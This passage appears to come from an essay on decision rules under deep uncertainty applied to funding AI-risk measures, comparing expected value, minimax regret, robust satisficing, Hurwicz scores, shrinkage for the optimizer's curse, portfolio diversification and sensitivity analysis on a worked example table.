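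Avoiding regret can require aggressive and expensive action. Rennels and colleagues compared climate policies across 100 economic models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than the policy with the highest expected value when all the models had equal weight. This is because cutting emissions too little can be much more costly than cutting them too much. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused about four times as much regret as emitting that much less than the ideal.

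The regret rule also gives a percentage point the same weight in every column of the robustness table. In the example, takeover is twice as bad as each of the other scenarios, so an analyst could reasonably double the regrets in the takeover column. The maximum regret for audits would then rise from 8 to 12, tying with alignment research, so audits win by this rule only if the analyst leaves severity out.

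#### How the menu changes the winner

A more basic defect is that a measure's regret depends on which other measures are on the list. If biodefence were unavailable, the best effect against misuse would be the centralised project's 6%. Regret in that column would then drop from 12 to 6 for alignment research and from 8 to 2 for audits. The two would tie with a maximum regret of 6, although neither has changed.

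With only those two measures on the list, the maximum regret is 4 for alignment research and 6 for audits. Alignment research therefore ranks below audits when the list has five measures, level with them when it has four, and above them when it has two.

Applicants for funding could exploit this. Anderson and Zachary prove that any option that is strictly the best in at least one scenario can win if somebody adds the right decoy. In the example, supporters of reasoning tools might propose a ban on workplace automation, even if nobody wants one. The ban would remove 20% of the loss from erosion, add 10% to the loss from takeover and have no other effect. The maximum regret of audits would rise to 18, because audits reduce the loss from erosion much less than the ban does. Reasoning tools would then win with a maximum regret of 14, compared with 20 for the ban itself.

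A funder can make such tricks harder by settling the list of options before anyone calculates regrets. Anderson and Zachary also suggest comparing each option with the median option in a scenario instead of the best one, since adding one extreme option affects the median much less.

Averaging the regrets with the scenario weights removes the problem, but it produces the same ranking as expected value. Alignment research has the lowest average regret, 4.65 points, followed by audits with 5.15. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a rule based on regret can avoid depending on irrelevant options only if it is equivalent to expected value.

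### Good enough in most scenarios

score = number of scenarios in which the effect reaches a chosen threshold

If a funder wants an effect of at least 3% in at least three scenarios, only audits qualify. The centralised project and reasoning tools each reach 3% in two scenarios, and alignment research and biodefence each reach it in one.

This is a simple form of "robust satisficing", looking for an option that is good enough under a wide range of conditions. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as an alternative to maximising expected value when people cannot meaningfully specify probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, compare it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most votes wins.

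Mogensen and Thorstad also raise the worry that measuring robustness reintroduces probabilities indirectly, though they think defenders may have an answer. The worry clearly applies to a robustness table, because counting scenarios weights them all equally.

The rule suits problems with a natural threshold. A water company has to meet demand, for example, but a little extra water may be of no use. AI risk has no such threshold, since an effect of 2.9% is almost as good as one of 3%. If the funder asked for 5% instead of 3%, audits would pass in no scenarios rather than three. The centralised project and reasoning tools would tie for first with two passes each, even though the centralised project makes lock-in 10% worse.

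A funder who uses this rule should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the effects, and add a limit on harm. Requiring that no effect be below −2%, for example, would exclude the centralised project. The threshold and the limit together come close to the definition of a robust measure.

### Mixing the best and worst cases

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 1951, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The user chooses a number α between 0 and 1 to express how pessimistic to be:

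Hurwicz score = α × worst effect + (1 − α) × best effect

With α = 1, this is the worst-case rule. With α = 0, only the best effect counts. With an equal mix, α = 0.5, biodefence wins:

| Measure | Worst effect | Best effect | Hurwicz score, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biodefence** | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| **Targeted alignment research** | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| **Reasoning tools** | 1% | 6% | 3.5% |
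| **Independent audits** | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| **Centralised project** | −10% | 8% | −1% |

The rule assumes that only the two extremes matter. Biodefence ranks above alignment research because 12% is more than 10%, although the 12% applies to a scenario with half the weight. Audits rank fourth because the rule doesn't count that they do fairly well in three scenarios.

The choice of α is also hard to justify. In the example, the top-ranked intervention changes from biodefence to audits when α rises above 0.8. The software package rapid.robustness, which calculates such scores, uses 0.5 by default, but that is not evidence that 0.5 is the right degree of pessimism.

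A Hurwicz score might suit a philanthropist who seeks occasional large successes and can tolerate failures. It is a poor fit for most decisions about AI risk, because an intervention may have a large effect only in a scenario that accounts for little of the expected loss.

### Why the rules disagree

McPhail and colleagues explain such disagreements by breaking each rule into three choices: what to measure, which scenarios to count and how to combine the results. Applied to the example, their scheme gives this table:

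| Rule | What it measures | Scenarios it counts | How it combines them | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected value** | Effect | All | Weighted average | Alignment research (4.0%) |
| **Best worst case** | Effect | The measure's worst | Takes the single value | Audits (2%) |
| **Smallest maximum regret** | Regret | The one with most regret | Takes the single value | Audits (8 points) |
| **Good enough in most** | Whether the effect reaches 3% | All | Count | Audits (3 of 4) |
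| **Hurwicz, equal mix** | Effect | The best and the worst | Average | Biodefence (6%) |

Two rules are more likely to agree if they make similar choices and the options keep the same order from one scenario to the next. If one option is better than another in every scenario, all the rules in the table rank it at least as high. Many AI risk measures target a single scenario, so their order differs widely between scenarios.

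McPhail and colleagues tested the explanation on three water-management problems: the water supply of southern Adelaide in Australia, the operation of Lake Como in Italy and flood protection on an invented Dutch river. They recorded how often two rules put a pair of options in the same order. The worst-case rule and the regret rule did so for 89% to 98% of pairs in the Italian and Dutch cases, but for only 46% in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide options failed completely in their worst scenario, so the worst-case rule ranked them as equal while the regret rule still separated them.

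In the running example, alignment research and biodefence also tie at 0% under the worst-case rule, although their maximum regrets are 12 and 9. Tables with several specialist measures tend to have such ties, because a specialist measure usually scores zero in at least one scenario. The worst-case rule therefore ranks specialist measures poorly, although it is good at exposing harm.

An equal-weight average and the regret rule agreed much more consistently in the three water problems, on 89% to 100% of pairs. They also agree in the running example, except that equal weights tie biodefence with reasoning tools. The disagreement between expected value and regret over alignment research therefore comes largely from the weights. With equal weights, both rules would pick audits.

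A cleverer rule is unlikely to end these disagreements. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studied which principles each rule satisfies. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* reports that different sets of natural but incompatible principles lead to different rules, so choosing a rule means deciding which principle to give up. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) applies five classical rules to one small example and gets five different rankings.

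#### How much the scenarios matter

The choice of scenarios can also affect the result, though perhaps less than expected. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, compared 4,611 ways to control pollution in an imaginary lake, using 300 sets of scenarios. Changing the set often changed the robustness scores by more than 10% but usually had little effect on the ranking. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020), a study of water users, did find different rankings when the researchers generated the scenarios in different ways.

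The lake study is only mildly reassuring for AI risk because its sets contained 20 to 100 scenarios each, all from one model of one lake, while the robustness table has four very different columns. Small sets especially affect rules that use only the extremes. Anderson and Zachary examined a 2015 recommendation on how much electricity capacity Britain should secure for a future winter. The two most extreme of the 19 scenarios alone determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. They conclude that such rules largely replace arguments about probabilities with arguments about which extreme scenarios to include.

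More varied scenarios also make it more important to design for robustness from the start. *Solving the robustness puzzle* (Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding operating policies for a proposed dam in northern Australia. The first found the best policies for each scenario separately and then selected the most robust of them. The second searched directly for robust policies. The results were almost the same when the scenarios were similar, but with diverse scenarios the direct search did much better at keeping enough water in the reservoir, though not at meeting demand. This is a reason for funders to ask applicants for proposals that work in several scenarios, instead of only choosing among measures designed for one.

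### Reporting three numbers

*How robust is a robust policy?* applied five robustness measures to European energy policy and recommends using several, because each captures a different aspect of robustness. For AI risk, a good selection is expected value, the worst cell and maximum regret. Expected value uses the weights, the worst cell reveals harm that an average can hide, and maximum regret shows how much better another measure would do in some scenario. None of the three requires an arbitrary threshold or degree of pessimism. The table should also name the scenario behind each extreme:

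| Measure | Expected value | Worst cell | Maximum regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeted alignment research** | 4.0% | 0% (misuse, erosion and lock-in) | 12 (misuse) |
| **Independent audits** | 3.5% | 2% (erosion) | 8 (misuse) |
| **Reasoning tools** | 2.85% | 1% (takeover and misuse) | 11 (misuse) |
| **Biodefence** | 2.8% | 0% (erosion and lock-in) | 9 (takeover) |
| **Centralised project** | 2.15% | −10% (lock-in) | 15 (lock-in) |

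Audits do better than reasoning tools, biodefence and the centralised project on expected value, worst cell and maximum regret. A funder who can support only one measure can therefore choose between alignment research and audits. Alignment research has an expected value half a percentage point higher, but audits have a better worst cell and a smaller maximum regret.

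## When a broadly useful measure beats a larger gain in one scenario

A supporter of alignment research has a strong argument against choosing audits, because extra credit for breadth would count the same gains twice. The expected value of 3.5% for audits already includes their effects in all four scenarios, and the 4.0% for alignment research already accounts for its having no effect in three of them. If the weights and effects are correct, a funder who picks audits gives up a further half-percentage-point reduction in expected loss for no reason.

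The objection also rules out splitting the budget. According to a comment on *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving*, maximising a linear objective always puts everything on one option. If each dollar buys as much as the one before, expected value is linear, so the whole budget should go to alignment research.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who prefers audits has to show that one of its premises is false. Three are open to doubt. The top estimate is probably too high, additional money spent on the same measure achieves less, and the weights may have too weak a basis to use as multipliers.

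### The optimizer's curse

A measure often tops a ranking partly because somebody overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and it arises even if no individual estimate is biased. In their simplest illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

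Smith and Winkler also simulated options that really differ in value. A consultant, Tim Nieman, later alerted them to an error in their results, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives larger disappointments, such as 0.54 instead of 0.22 for a gap of 1. Gaps and disappointments are both in standard deviations of the error:

| Gap between the true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment |
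|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Rankings are most likely to mislead when the estimates are uncertain and close together. Alignment research leads audits by only 0.5 percentage points, and its estimate could easily be off by 2 points.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who had worked on the same problem independently, stresses that the curse makes a funder expect too much from the chosen option but does not mean the choice was bad. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The order changes only when some estimates are less reliable than others, because a larger likely error gives a mediocre measure a better chance of looking excellent.

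#### Correcting the running example

The remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior, which is what the analyst would have expected of a typical measure before studying this one. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The less reliable the estimate, the further it moves:

adjusted value = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

k = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation.

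Suppose that every effect in the running example carries an error of 50%, meaning that the error's standard deviation is half the size of the effect. Alignment research has a single effect of 10%, which could be off by 5 points, so the error in its expected value is 0.40 × 5 = 2.0 points. Audits have four effects, and their errors add 0.8, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.3 points. If these are independent, some effects will be too high and others too low, and the errors will partly cancel:

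√(0.8² + 0.4² + 0.25² + 0.3²) = 0.98

Suppose also that a typical measure removes 2% of the total expected loss, with a standard deviation of 1 point from one measure to another. For alignment research, k is 1 ÷ (1 + 2.0²) = 0.20, and the adjusted value is 2 + 0.20 × (4.0 − 2) = 2.40%. The same calculation for the other measures, again with independent errors, gives:

| Measure | Expected value | Error, in points | k | Adjusted value |
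|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent audits** | 3.5% | 0.98 | 0.51 | 2.77% |
| **Reasoning tools** | 2.85% | 0.87 | 0.57 | 2.48% |
| **Targeted alignment research** | 4.0% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.40% |
| **Biodefence** | 2.8% | 1.22 | 0.40 | 2.32% |
| **Centralised project** | 2.15% | 1.90 | 0.22 | 2.03% |

Audits rank first, and alignment research drops to third place. Audits gain because their total depends on four estimates that are unlikely to all be too high at once, not because the formula gives extra credit for breadth itself.

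That last assumption is open to doubt. All four cells in the audit row use the same 0.2 for the added chance of adoption, so if the true figure is 0.1, all four are double what they should be. A halo effect would also inflate the whole row. If the four errors are fully correlated, they add up to 1.75 points, and the adjusted value of audits falls to 2.37%, just below that of alignment research.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, which somewhat favors audits because they stay ahead of alignment research until the correlation between each pair of errors reaches about 0.85. But a funder who wants this protection against errors should check where the four estimates came from. The estimates offer much more protection if four people made them after considering different pathways than if one enthusiast guessed them all.

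The prior is the weaker part of the calculation. If measures typically differed by 3 points instead of 1, a high estimate would be less surprising and need less correction, and alignment research would lead again, by 3.38% to 3.36%. Companies that run many experiments can estimate this spread from past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a method of this kind on real cases at Meta, where it reduced bias more than existing methods did. Nobody has a comparable record of how much past measures reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe.

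The exact adjusted values are therefore unreliable, but the direction of the correction is more certain. When a measure leads because of one large, poorly supported effect, part of that lead is probably luck.

### Diminishing returns

The second million dollars for a measure usually buys less than the first, because the best researchers already have jobs and the most promising projects already have money. The writer Brian Tomasik adds that a new organisation can't grow quickly even if it suddenly receives millions, and that the charity that does the most good with its first dollar may not do the most with later ones.

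Suppose that a funder has two units of budget, and that a second unit of the same measure achieves half as much as the first:

| How the funder spends two units | Expected value |
|---|---|
| **Two on alignment research** | 4.0% + 2.0% = 6.0% |
| **Two on audits** | 3.5% + 1.75% = 5.25% |
| **One on each** | 4.0% + 3.5% = 7.5% |

The sum for the mixed budget is slightly too high, because audits would reduce a takeover risk that alignment research had already lowered. Together, the two would remove 13.6% of the loss from takeover instead of 14%, which lowers the total by less than 0.2 points.

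The mixed budget is better whenever the second unit of alignment research achieves less than 87.5% (3.5 ÷ 4.0) of what the first one did, so returns don't have to fall by half.

Diminishing returns favour buying a variety of measures, and audits benefit only because they are the next best one to buy. Combining alignment research with biodefence, another specialist measure, would give 6.8%, which also beats two units of alignment research. Diminishing returns don't affect the choice of a funder who can buy only one unit.

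Some measures, such as a laboratory that needs a minimum amount of equipment or a campaign that has to win a vote, may achieve nothing with half their budget. Splitting money between two such projects could waste all of it, so a funder should ask each applicant what half the grant would buy.

### When nobody can supply the weights

The most ambitious defence of robustness rejects the probability weights, because a measure can be the best choice on someone's best-guess probabilities and a terrible one on others that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the main worry behind robust satisficing, the "good enough" rule described earlier. They contrast it with the philosopher John Broome's recommendation to make the best guess one can, even about the climate, and maximise expected value anyway.

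To make the worry precise, philosophers picture an uncertain person's beliefs as a committee. Each member has a complete set of probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. Let three members put the probability of takeover at 3%, 8% and 18%, the same range as in the section on weights, and agree about everything else. They would calculate these expected values:

| Probability of takeover | Alignment research | Audits | Reasoning tools | Biodefence | Centralised project |
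|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| **8%** | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2.85% | 2.8% | 2.15% |
| **18%** | 6.0% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

If each member votes for their favourite measure, alignment research wins with two votes, reasoning tools get one and audits get none. If each member instead approves every measure that removes at least 3% of the loss, audits win because they are the only measure all three members approve.

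Mogensen and Thorstad prefer approval voting to voting for a favourite because it avoids splitting the vote. In their example, 60% of voters want a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% want only the tax. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, giving each version 30%, and the tax wins. Funders face the same problem, since anyone can present one proposal as several. Approval voting solves it only if the threshold for approval is fixed in advance. Researchers at RAND usually define "good enough" by regret, which depends on the other options, and Mogensen and Thorstad reject that version. They add that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms, so a climate disaster that made Earth uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if nobody could have prevented it.

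They don't claim to have shown that approval voting is the best way to combine the committee's views. They think the strongest objection to their argument is that other voting methods need no threshold.

#### Do the probabilities come back in?

A more serious objection is that robust satisficing relies on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Somebody has to decide how much each committee member counts before we can say that most of the committee approves of a measure. Suppose each of the three counts for a third because each has a one-in-three chance of being right. The probability of takeover is then the average, (3% + 8% + 18%) ÷ 3 = 9.7%. With a single probability, the funder can go back to expected value, and alignment research beats audits by about 4.5% to 3.5%. The statistician Leonard Savage made the general argument that uncertainty about which probability is correct can be reduced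 to a single probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, which draws on some philosophers' view that vague evidence calls for vague beliefs. On this view, the whole committee, rather than any single member, represents the right response to the evidence. A member's share of the committee is then not its chance of being right, so the funder doesn't have to average across members.

The reply is coherent but fits awkwardly with the usual language of deep uncertainty. Mogensen and Thorstad observe that researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists and nobody has found it. The reply also works only for a committee of probabilities. Someone who counts the scenarios in which a measure does well is counting possible futures, and only one of those will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge much harder to escape in that case.

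Thorstad's later paper, *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, gives robustness a more modest role. It treats robust decision-making as a heuristic, a practical procedure that helps institutions choose well without defining what makes a choice right. In the paper's example, planners had to decide how high to build a flood wall along the Thames in London so that it would last until 2100, although climate models gave no reliable predictions for the city. An institution has the resources to compare many futures, and it has to explain its decision to people who would not all accept the same forecast.

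This version is the easiest to defend for AI risk. A foundation's trustees can agree with the opening objection in principle and still pick audits because all of them, whatever their probability of takeover, think audits are worth the money. But a heuristic should be justified by its results, and Mogensen and Thorstad pointed out in 2022 that nobody can yet observe the long-run results of policies chosen this way, so the case for it rests on how sensible the procedure looks. That may be enough to decide between two measures half a point apart, but not to override a large difference in expected value that every committee member finds.

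### The case for specialist measures

Some funders look for large successes and accept that most of their projects may fail. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, explains this approach in *Hits-Based Giving*. It considers a million-dollar grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. When it first described this approach in 2016, it was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

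The argument from history is that a few successes can make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation funded crop yield research that led to the Green Revolution, which may have saved a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded the early research behind the contraceptive pill when almost nobody else would. Coefficient Giving also cites its own 2017 bet on a plan to design proteins with machine learning at the laboratory of David Baker, who went on to share the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

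As Open Philanthropy acknowledged, lists of successes can mislead because people forget the failures. Coefficient Giving also reports several disappointments, including one relevant to biodefence. After COVID-19, it supported advocacy for better pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came.

Hits-based giving is compatible with expected value, but it adds the belief that the results of ambitious projects vary enormously. That belief affects the correction for the optimizer's curse. If specialist measures differ from one another by 2 points instead of 1, the adjusted value of alignment research rises from 2.40% to 3.0%, which is higher than the 2.77% for audits. How much to shrink a bold estimate therefore depends on how often bold projects of that kind have been hits.

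Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are optimistic more often than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk projects in some cases.

The comparison with business investment is also limited because shareholders can lose only what they put in. *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* warns that a failed project in this field can do damage, for example by speeding up AI development or intensifying competition between AI companies. In the running example, hits-based giving suits alignment research and biodefence, which at worst have no effect, but it is a poor argument for the centralised project, which makes lock-in 10% worse.

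#### Neglected niches

Coefficient Giving argues that an idea with strong evidence and expert agreement behind it probably has funding already, while strange or uncertain ideas go without. A funder who looks for measures that everyone likes could therefore end up choosing the ones that already have the most funders.

If others have already paid for one unit of audits, the next unit has an expected value of 1.75% under the diminishing returns used above. That is less than the value of the first unit of any other measure on the list, so audits would be the worst use of the money even though they would be just as robust as before.

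A popular measure may still lack funding, because experts can agree that it is good while each assumes that somebody else will pay for it. The funder has to find out what others spend on it.

#### Personal skill

The table's effects assume an average team, but people are much better at some kinds of work than at others. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* recommends personal fit as a reasonable way for most people to choose among the interventions it lists.

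In the table, biodefence has an expected value of 2.8% and alignment research 4.0%. A virologist should therefore stay in biodefence if their productivity relative to the average worker would be at least 4.0 ÷ 2.8 = 1.43 times as high there as in alignment research. A gap that size is easy to believe for someone with ten years of laboratory experience, but less plausible for a student with only a mild preference for biology.

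A foundation that has worked with public health agencies for years can also judge biodefence proposals better than proposals on the inner workings of AI models, and choosing better projects increases the effect of its funding.

### Robustness from a mix of specialists

A portfolio can be robust even if none of its parts is. Suppose that a funder divides one unit of budget equally between alignment research, biodefence and reasoning tools, and that a third of the money buys a third of each effect:

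| | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mix of three specialists** | 4.0% | 4.3% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 3.22% |
| **Independent audits** | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 3.5% |

The two rows are almost identical except for lock-in, where audits do more than twice as well. The mix has a slightly smaller maximum regret, 7.7 points compared with 8. So even a funder who insists on helping in every scenario can buy a mix instead of a single measure that helps in all of them.

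The assumption that a third of the money buys a third of the effect probably understates the mix's value, because with diminishing returns the first part of a budget achieves the most. If a third of the money bought more than about 36% of each effect, the mix would have a higher expected value than audits. A measure that achieves nothing below a certain budget would instead lower the mix's value.

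Another advantage of the mix is that its parts can fail separately. If the biodefence project fails, the money for alignment research and reasoning tools can still reduce risk, whereas all four gains from an audit law disappear if the campaign for it fails. But three small grants take more effort to choose and supervise than one large one, and the funder needs to understand three fields.

### One donor and the whole field

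Many donors dislike the thought that their own gift might achieve nothing. This is an understandable but bad reason to prefer audits, which help a little whatever happens. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show in *On the desire to make a difference* that caution about one's own impact can make the world worse.

In their example, two donors each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but causes a small harm. Each donor's risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference picks the safe project. If both do so, they save four lives and cause the harm twice, whereas if both took the risk, they would save four lives without any harm. One donor would then have achieved nothing, but the people in danger have no reason to care which donor saved them.

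Specialist measures resemble the risky projects, since each pays off mainly in its own scenario. Imagine three donors with one unit of budget each. In one case, all three play safe and fund audits, with the second unit achieving half as much as the first and the third a quarter. In the other case, each funds a different specialist measure:

| What the three donors fund | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in | Expected value |
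|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audits, three times** | 7% | 7% | 3.5% | 7% | 6.1% |
| **Alignment research, biodefence and reasoning tools** | 12% | 13% | 6% | 5% | 9.65% |

The three specialist interventions do better in every scenario except lock-in, so the field gains little if every donor makes the same cautious choice. Audits still belong in the portfolio, because replacing biodefence with one unit of audits would raise the total to 10.35%.

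A small donor can therefore ignore the balance of their own giving and fund whatever the next dollar would help most, given what everyone else already funds. That will often be a single specialist measure. A donor who supplies most of the field's money has to fund a mix of measures, because its grants largely determine the field's balance and its own spending is enough to run into diminishing returns.

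This advice fails if small donors all follow it at once. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* explains that many people who each give to the charity they think best can together give it so much that it is no longer the best choice. *Dialogue on Donation Splitting* mentions a simple solution, a running counter of donations on every organisation's website, but donors don't have such good information in practice. They can instead ask organisations how much they have already raised, or give through a shared fund whose managers have an overview of the funding. Splitting a donation is a cruder way to avoid overfunding one charity, and it makes sense mainly for people who expect many others to reason exactly as they do.

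Donors also have practical and psychological reasons to spread their money. *Philanthropic diversification* notes that supporting several organisations makes it easier to learn about each, and that even a risk-neutral donor may lose heart after a complete failure. A donor can learn most of this through small grants and still give the bulk of the money where it does the most good.

### Plans that need every part to work

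A measure can help in all four scenarios and still be fragile, because its success may depend on many conditions. Suppose a plan has eight independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and fails if any step fails. The plan then has a 43% chance of working (0.9⁸). At 80% per step, the chance is 17%.

By contrast, adding separate approaches raises the overall chance of success when any one of them would be enough. If three independent projects each have a 43% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 80%.

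The steps in a plan are seldom independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can make the plan look less likely to succeed than it is. A government willing to pass an audit law, for example, is also more likely to enforce it. Each probability should therefore assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Separate approaches can also be linked, since three projects that all need AI companies to cooperate could fail together.

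Plan A, the international slowdown described earlier, depends on a long chain of conditions. The United States and China have to agree, inspectors have to find nearly all the chips, and the threat of retaliation has to remain credible for a decade. If the deal breaks late, the unused computing power that Forethought warns about may leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried, whereas most plans only waste effort when a condition fails.

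*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* proposes a "playbook" instead of a plan. A plan is appropriate for something like starting a company, where failure is nearly certain unless several specific things all happen. A playbook is a set of actions that each improve the odds, even if people neglect the others. The proposed playbook has four categories, which are alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security.

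Safety standards are a good example of how partial success can help, because each stage of adoption has some value even if the next never comes. If several leading companies adopted a vague, voluntary standard, fear of bad publicity might make them more careful. A government could then write the standard into law, and later press other countries to do the same.

The playbook approach assumes that the chance of avoiding disaster is already reasonable and that modest improvements can raise it. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* acknowledges that many people disagree and think the outlook is so poor that only a real plan offers any hope. If they are right, small gains from separate measures may add up to very little, and an ambitious plan with a 17% chance of success could be the better choice. Even then, the plan's designers can limit the loss if one step fails. For example, a campaign for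 a treaty could spend part of its money on training inspectors and developing ways to monitor chips, which individual countries could use if the treaty never came into force.

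## Testing the ranking and keeping it up to date

In the running example, alignment research has a small lead over audits. Before acting on that lead, a funder should work out how much each estimate would have to change to reverse the order of the two.

### The break-even weight

A break-even weight is the scenario weight at which two measures swap places in the ranking. When takeover's weight changes, the simplest convention is to keep the other three weights in the same proportion to each other. In the running example, misuse, erosion and lock-in have weights of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, so they get 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4 of the weight not given to takeover.

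Outside takeover, the average effect of audits is therefore 1/3 × 4% + 5/12 × 2% + 1/4 × 4% = 3.17%. If w is takeover's weight, the expected values, in per cent, are:

alignment research = 10w

audits = 4w + 3.17 × (1 − w)

The two are equal when 9.17w = 3.17, which gives w = 0.345. Alignment research beats audits only if takeover's weight exceeds 34.5%.

The example's weight of 40% is only slightly above that. If nothing else changed, lowering the takeover probability from 8% to 6.3% would reach break-even, and 6.3% is within the 3% to 18% range of estimates used earlier.

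Audits have the highest expected value only when takeover's weight is between 23.4% and 34.5%. Below 23.4%, which corresponds to a takeover probability of about 3.7%, reasoning tools come first.

### A value judgement that reverses the order

Suppose the funder's trustees decide that a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as an AI takeover, and raise lock-in's relative loss from 0.5 to 1. Lock-in's probability times loss doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, and the total rises from 0.20 to 0.23:

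| | Takeover | Misuse | Erosion | Lock-in | Alignment research | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relative loss from lock-in of 0.5** | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 4.00% | 3.50% |
| **Relative loss from lock-in of 1** | 0.348 | 0.174 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 3.48% | 3.57% |

Audits now rank first because one value judgement changed. The forecasts and the evidence on both measures are the same as before. The order reverses at a relative loss of about 0.92.

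Audits now rank above alignment research, because takeover's weight is still 34.8% while the break-even weight has risen from 34.5% to 35.7%. It rose because audits do better against lock-in than against erosion, and lock-in now makes up more of the weight on the scenarios other than takeover. A break-even weight is valid only for particular proportions among those other scenarios, so anyone who quotes one should give the proportions too.

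The reversal matters little because a funder who chose wrongly would lose only 0.09 percentage points. The loss is larger far from the break-even point. If the probability of takeover were 18%, choosing audits over alignment research would give up 2.3 points.

### Which estimates to check first

The same calculation works for any number in the table. Changing one input at a time gives these break-even points:

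| Input | Value in the example | Audits overtake alignment research if it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect of alignment research on takeover** | 10% | below 8.75% |
| **Added chance of an audit law** | 0.20 | above 0.23 |
| **Probability of takeover** | 8% | below 6.3% |
| **Probability of misuse** | 8% | above 13% |
| **Relative loss from lock-in** | 0.5 | above 0.92 |
| **Probability of erosion** | 10% | above 20% |

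The ranking is most sensitive to the effect of alignment research and the added chance of an audit law, where a change of about an eighth or a seventh is enough to reverse it. Both are among the most uncertain numbers in the example. The probability of erosion would have to double to reverse the ranking, so a funder choosing between these two measures should probably not pay for better forecasts of erosion first.

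Testing one input at a time can make a ranking look more stable than it is. Alignment research would keep its lead if only the probability of takeover fell to 7%, or if only lock-in's relative loss rose to 0.7, but if both happened, audits would overtake it by 3.50% to 3.47%. A dozen uncertain inputs have far too many combinations to try by hand.

### Robust Decision Making

RAND's Robust Decision Making uses a computer to search these combinations for the conditions under which a plan fails. It has four steps:

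1. **Propose a strategy.** Analysts usually start with the current plan, and define what would count as failure.
2. **Run it through many simulated futures.** Each future combines one value for every uncertain input. Analysts don't need to know how likely any of these futures is.
3. **Find the cluster where the strategy fails.** In this step, called scenario discovery, an algorithm looks for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share and few of the successes do. One such algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, repeatedly cuts away slices of the data that contain few failures.
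4. **Revise the strategy and test it again.** The decision-makers judge whether the bad futures are plausible enough to justify the cost of protection.

The last step therefore does depend on probability, but people only have to decide whether one kind of future is likely enough to worry about. This is easier than estimating the probability of every possible future.

A small version fits on a page. Take three probabilities of takeover and four relative losses from lock-in, and keep everything else in the running example fixed. This gives 12 futures, with these measures in the lead:

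| Probability of takeover | Lock-in 0.1 as bad | Lock-in 0.5 as bad | Lock-in equally bad | Lock-in 1.5 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3%** | Biodefence | Reasoning tools | Reasoning tools | Reasoning tools |
| **8%** | Alignment research | Alignment research | Audits | Audits |
| **18%** | Alignment research | Alignment research | Alignment research | Alignment research |

Suppose the strategy is to fund alignment research, and that it fails if it falls at least half a percentage point behind the best measure. It fails in five futures: all four in the top row, where takeover has a probability of 3%, and the one where takeover has a probability of 8% and lock-in is 1.5 times as bad as takeover. (If lock-in is only as bad as takeover, the strategy trails audits by just 0.09 points at that probability.) The 3% condition covers four of the five failures and no successes, so the weakness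 to repair is the strategy's performance when takeover is that unlikely.

#### Water planning in California

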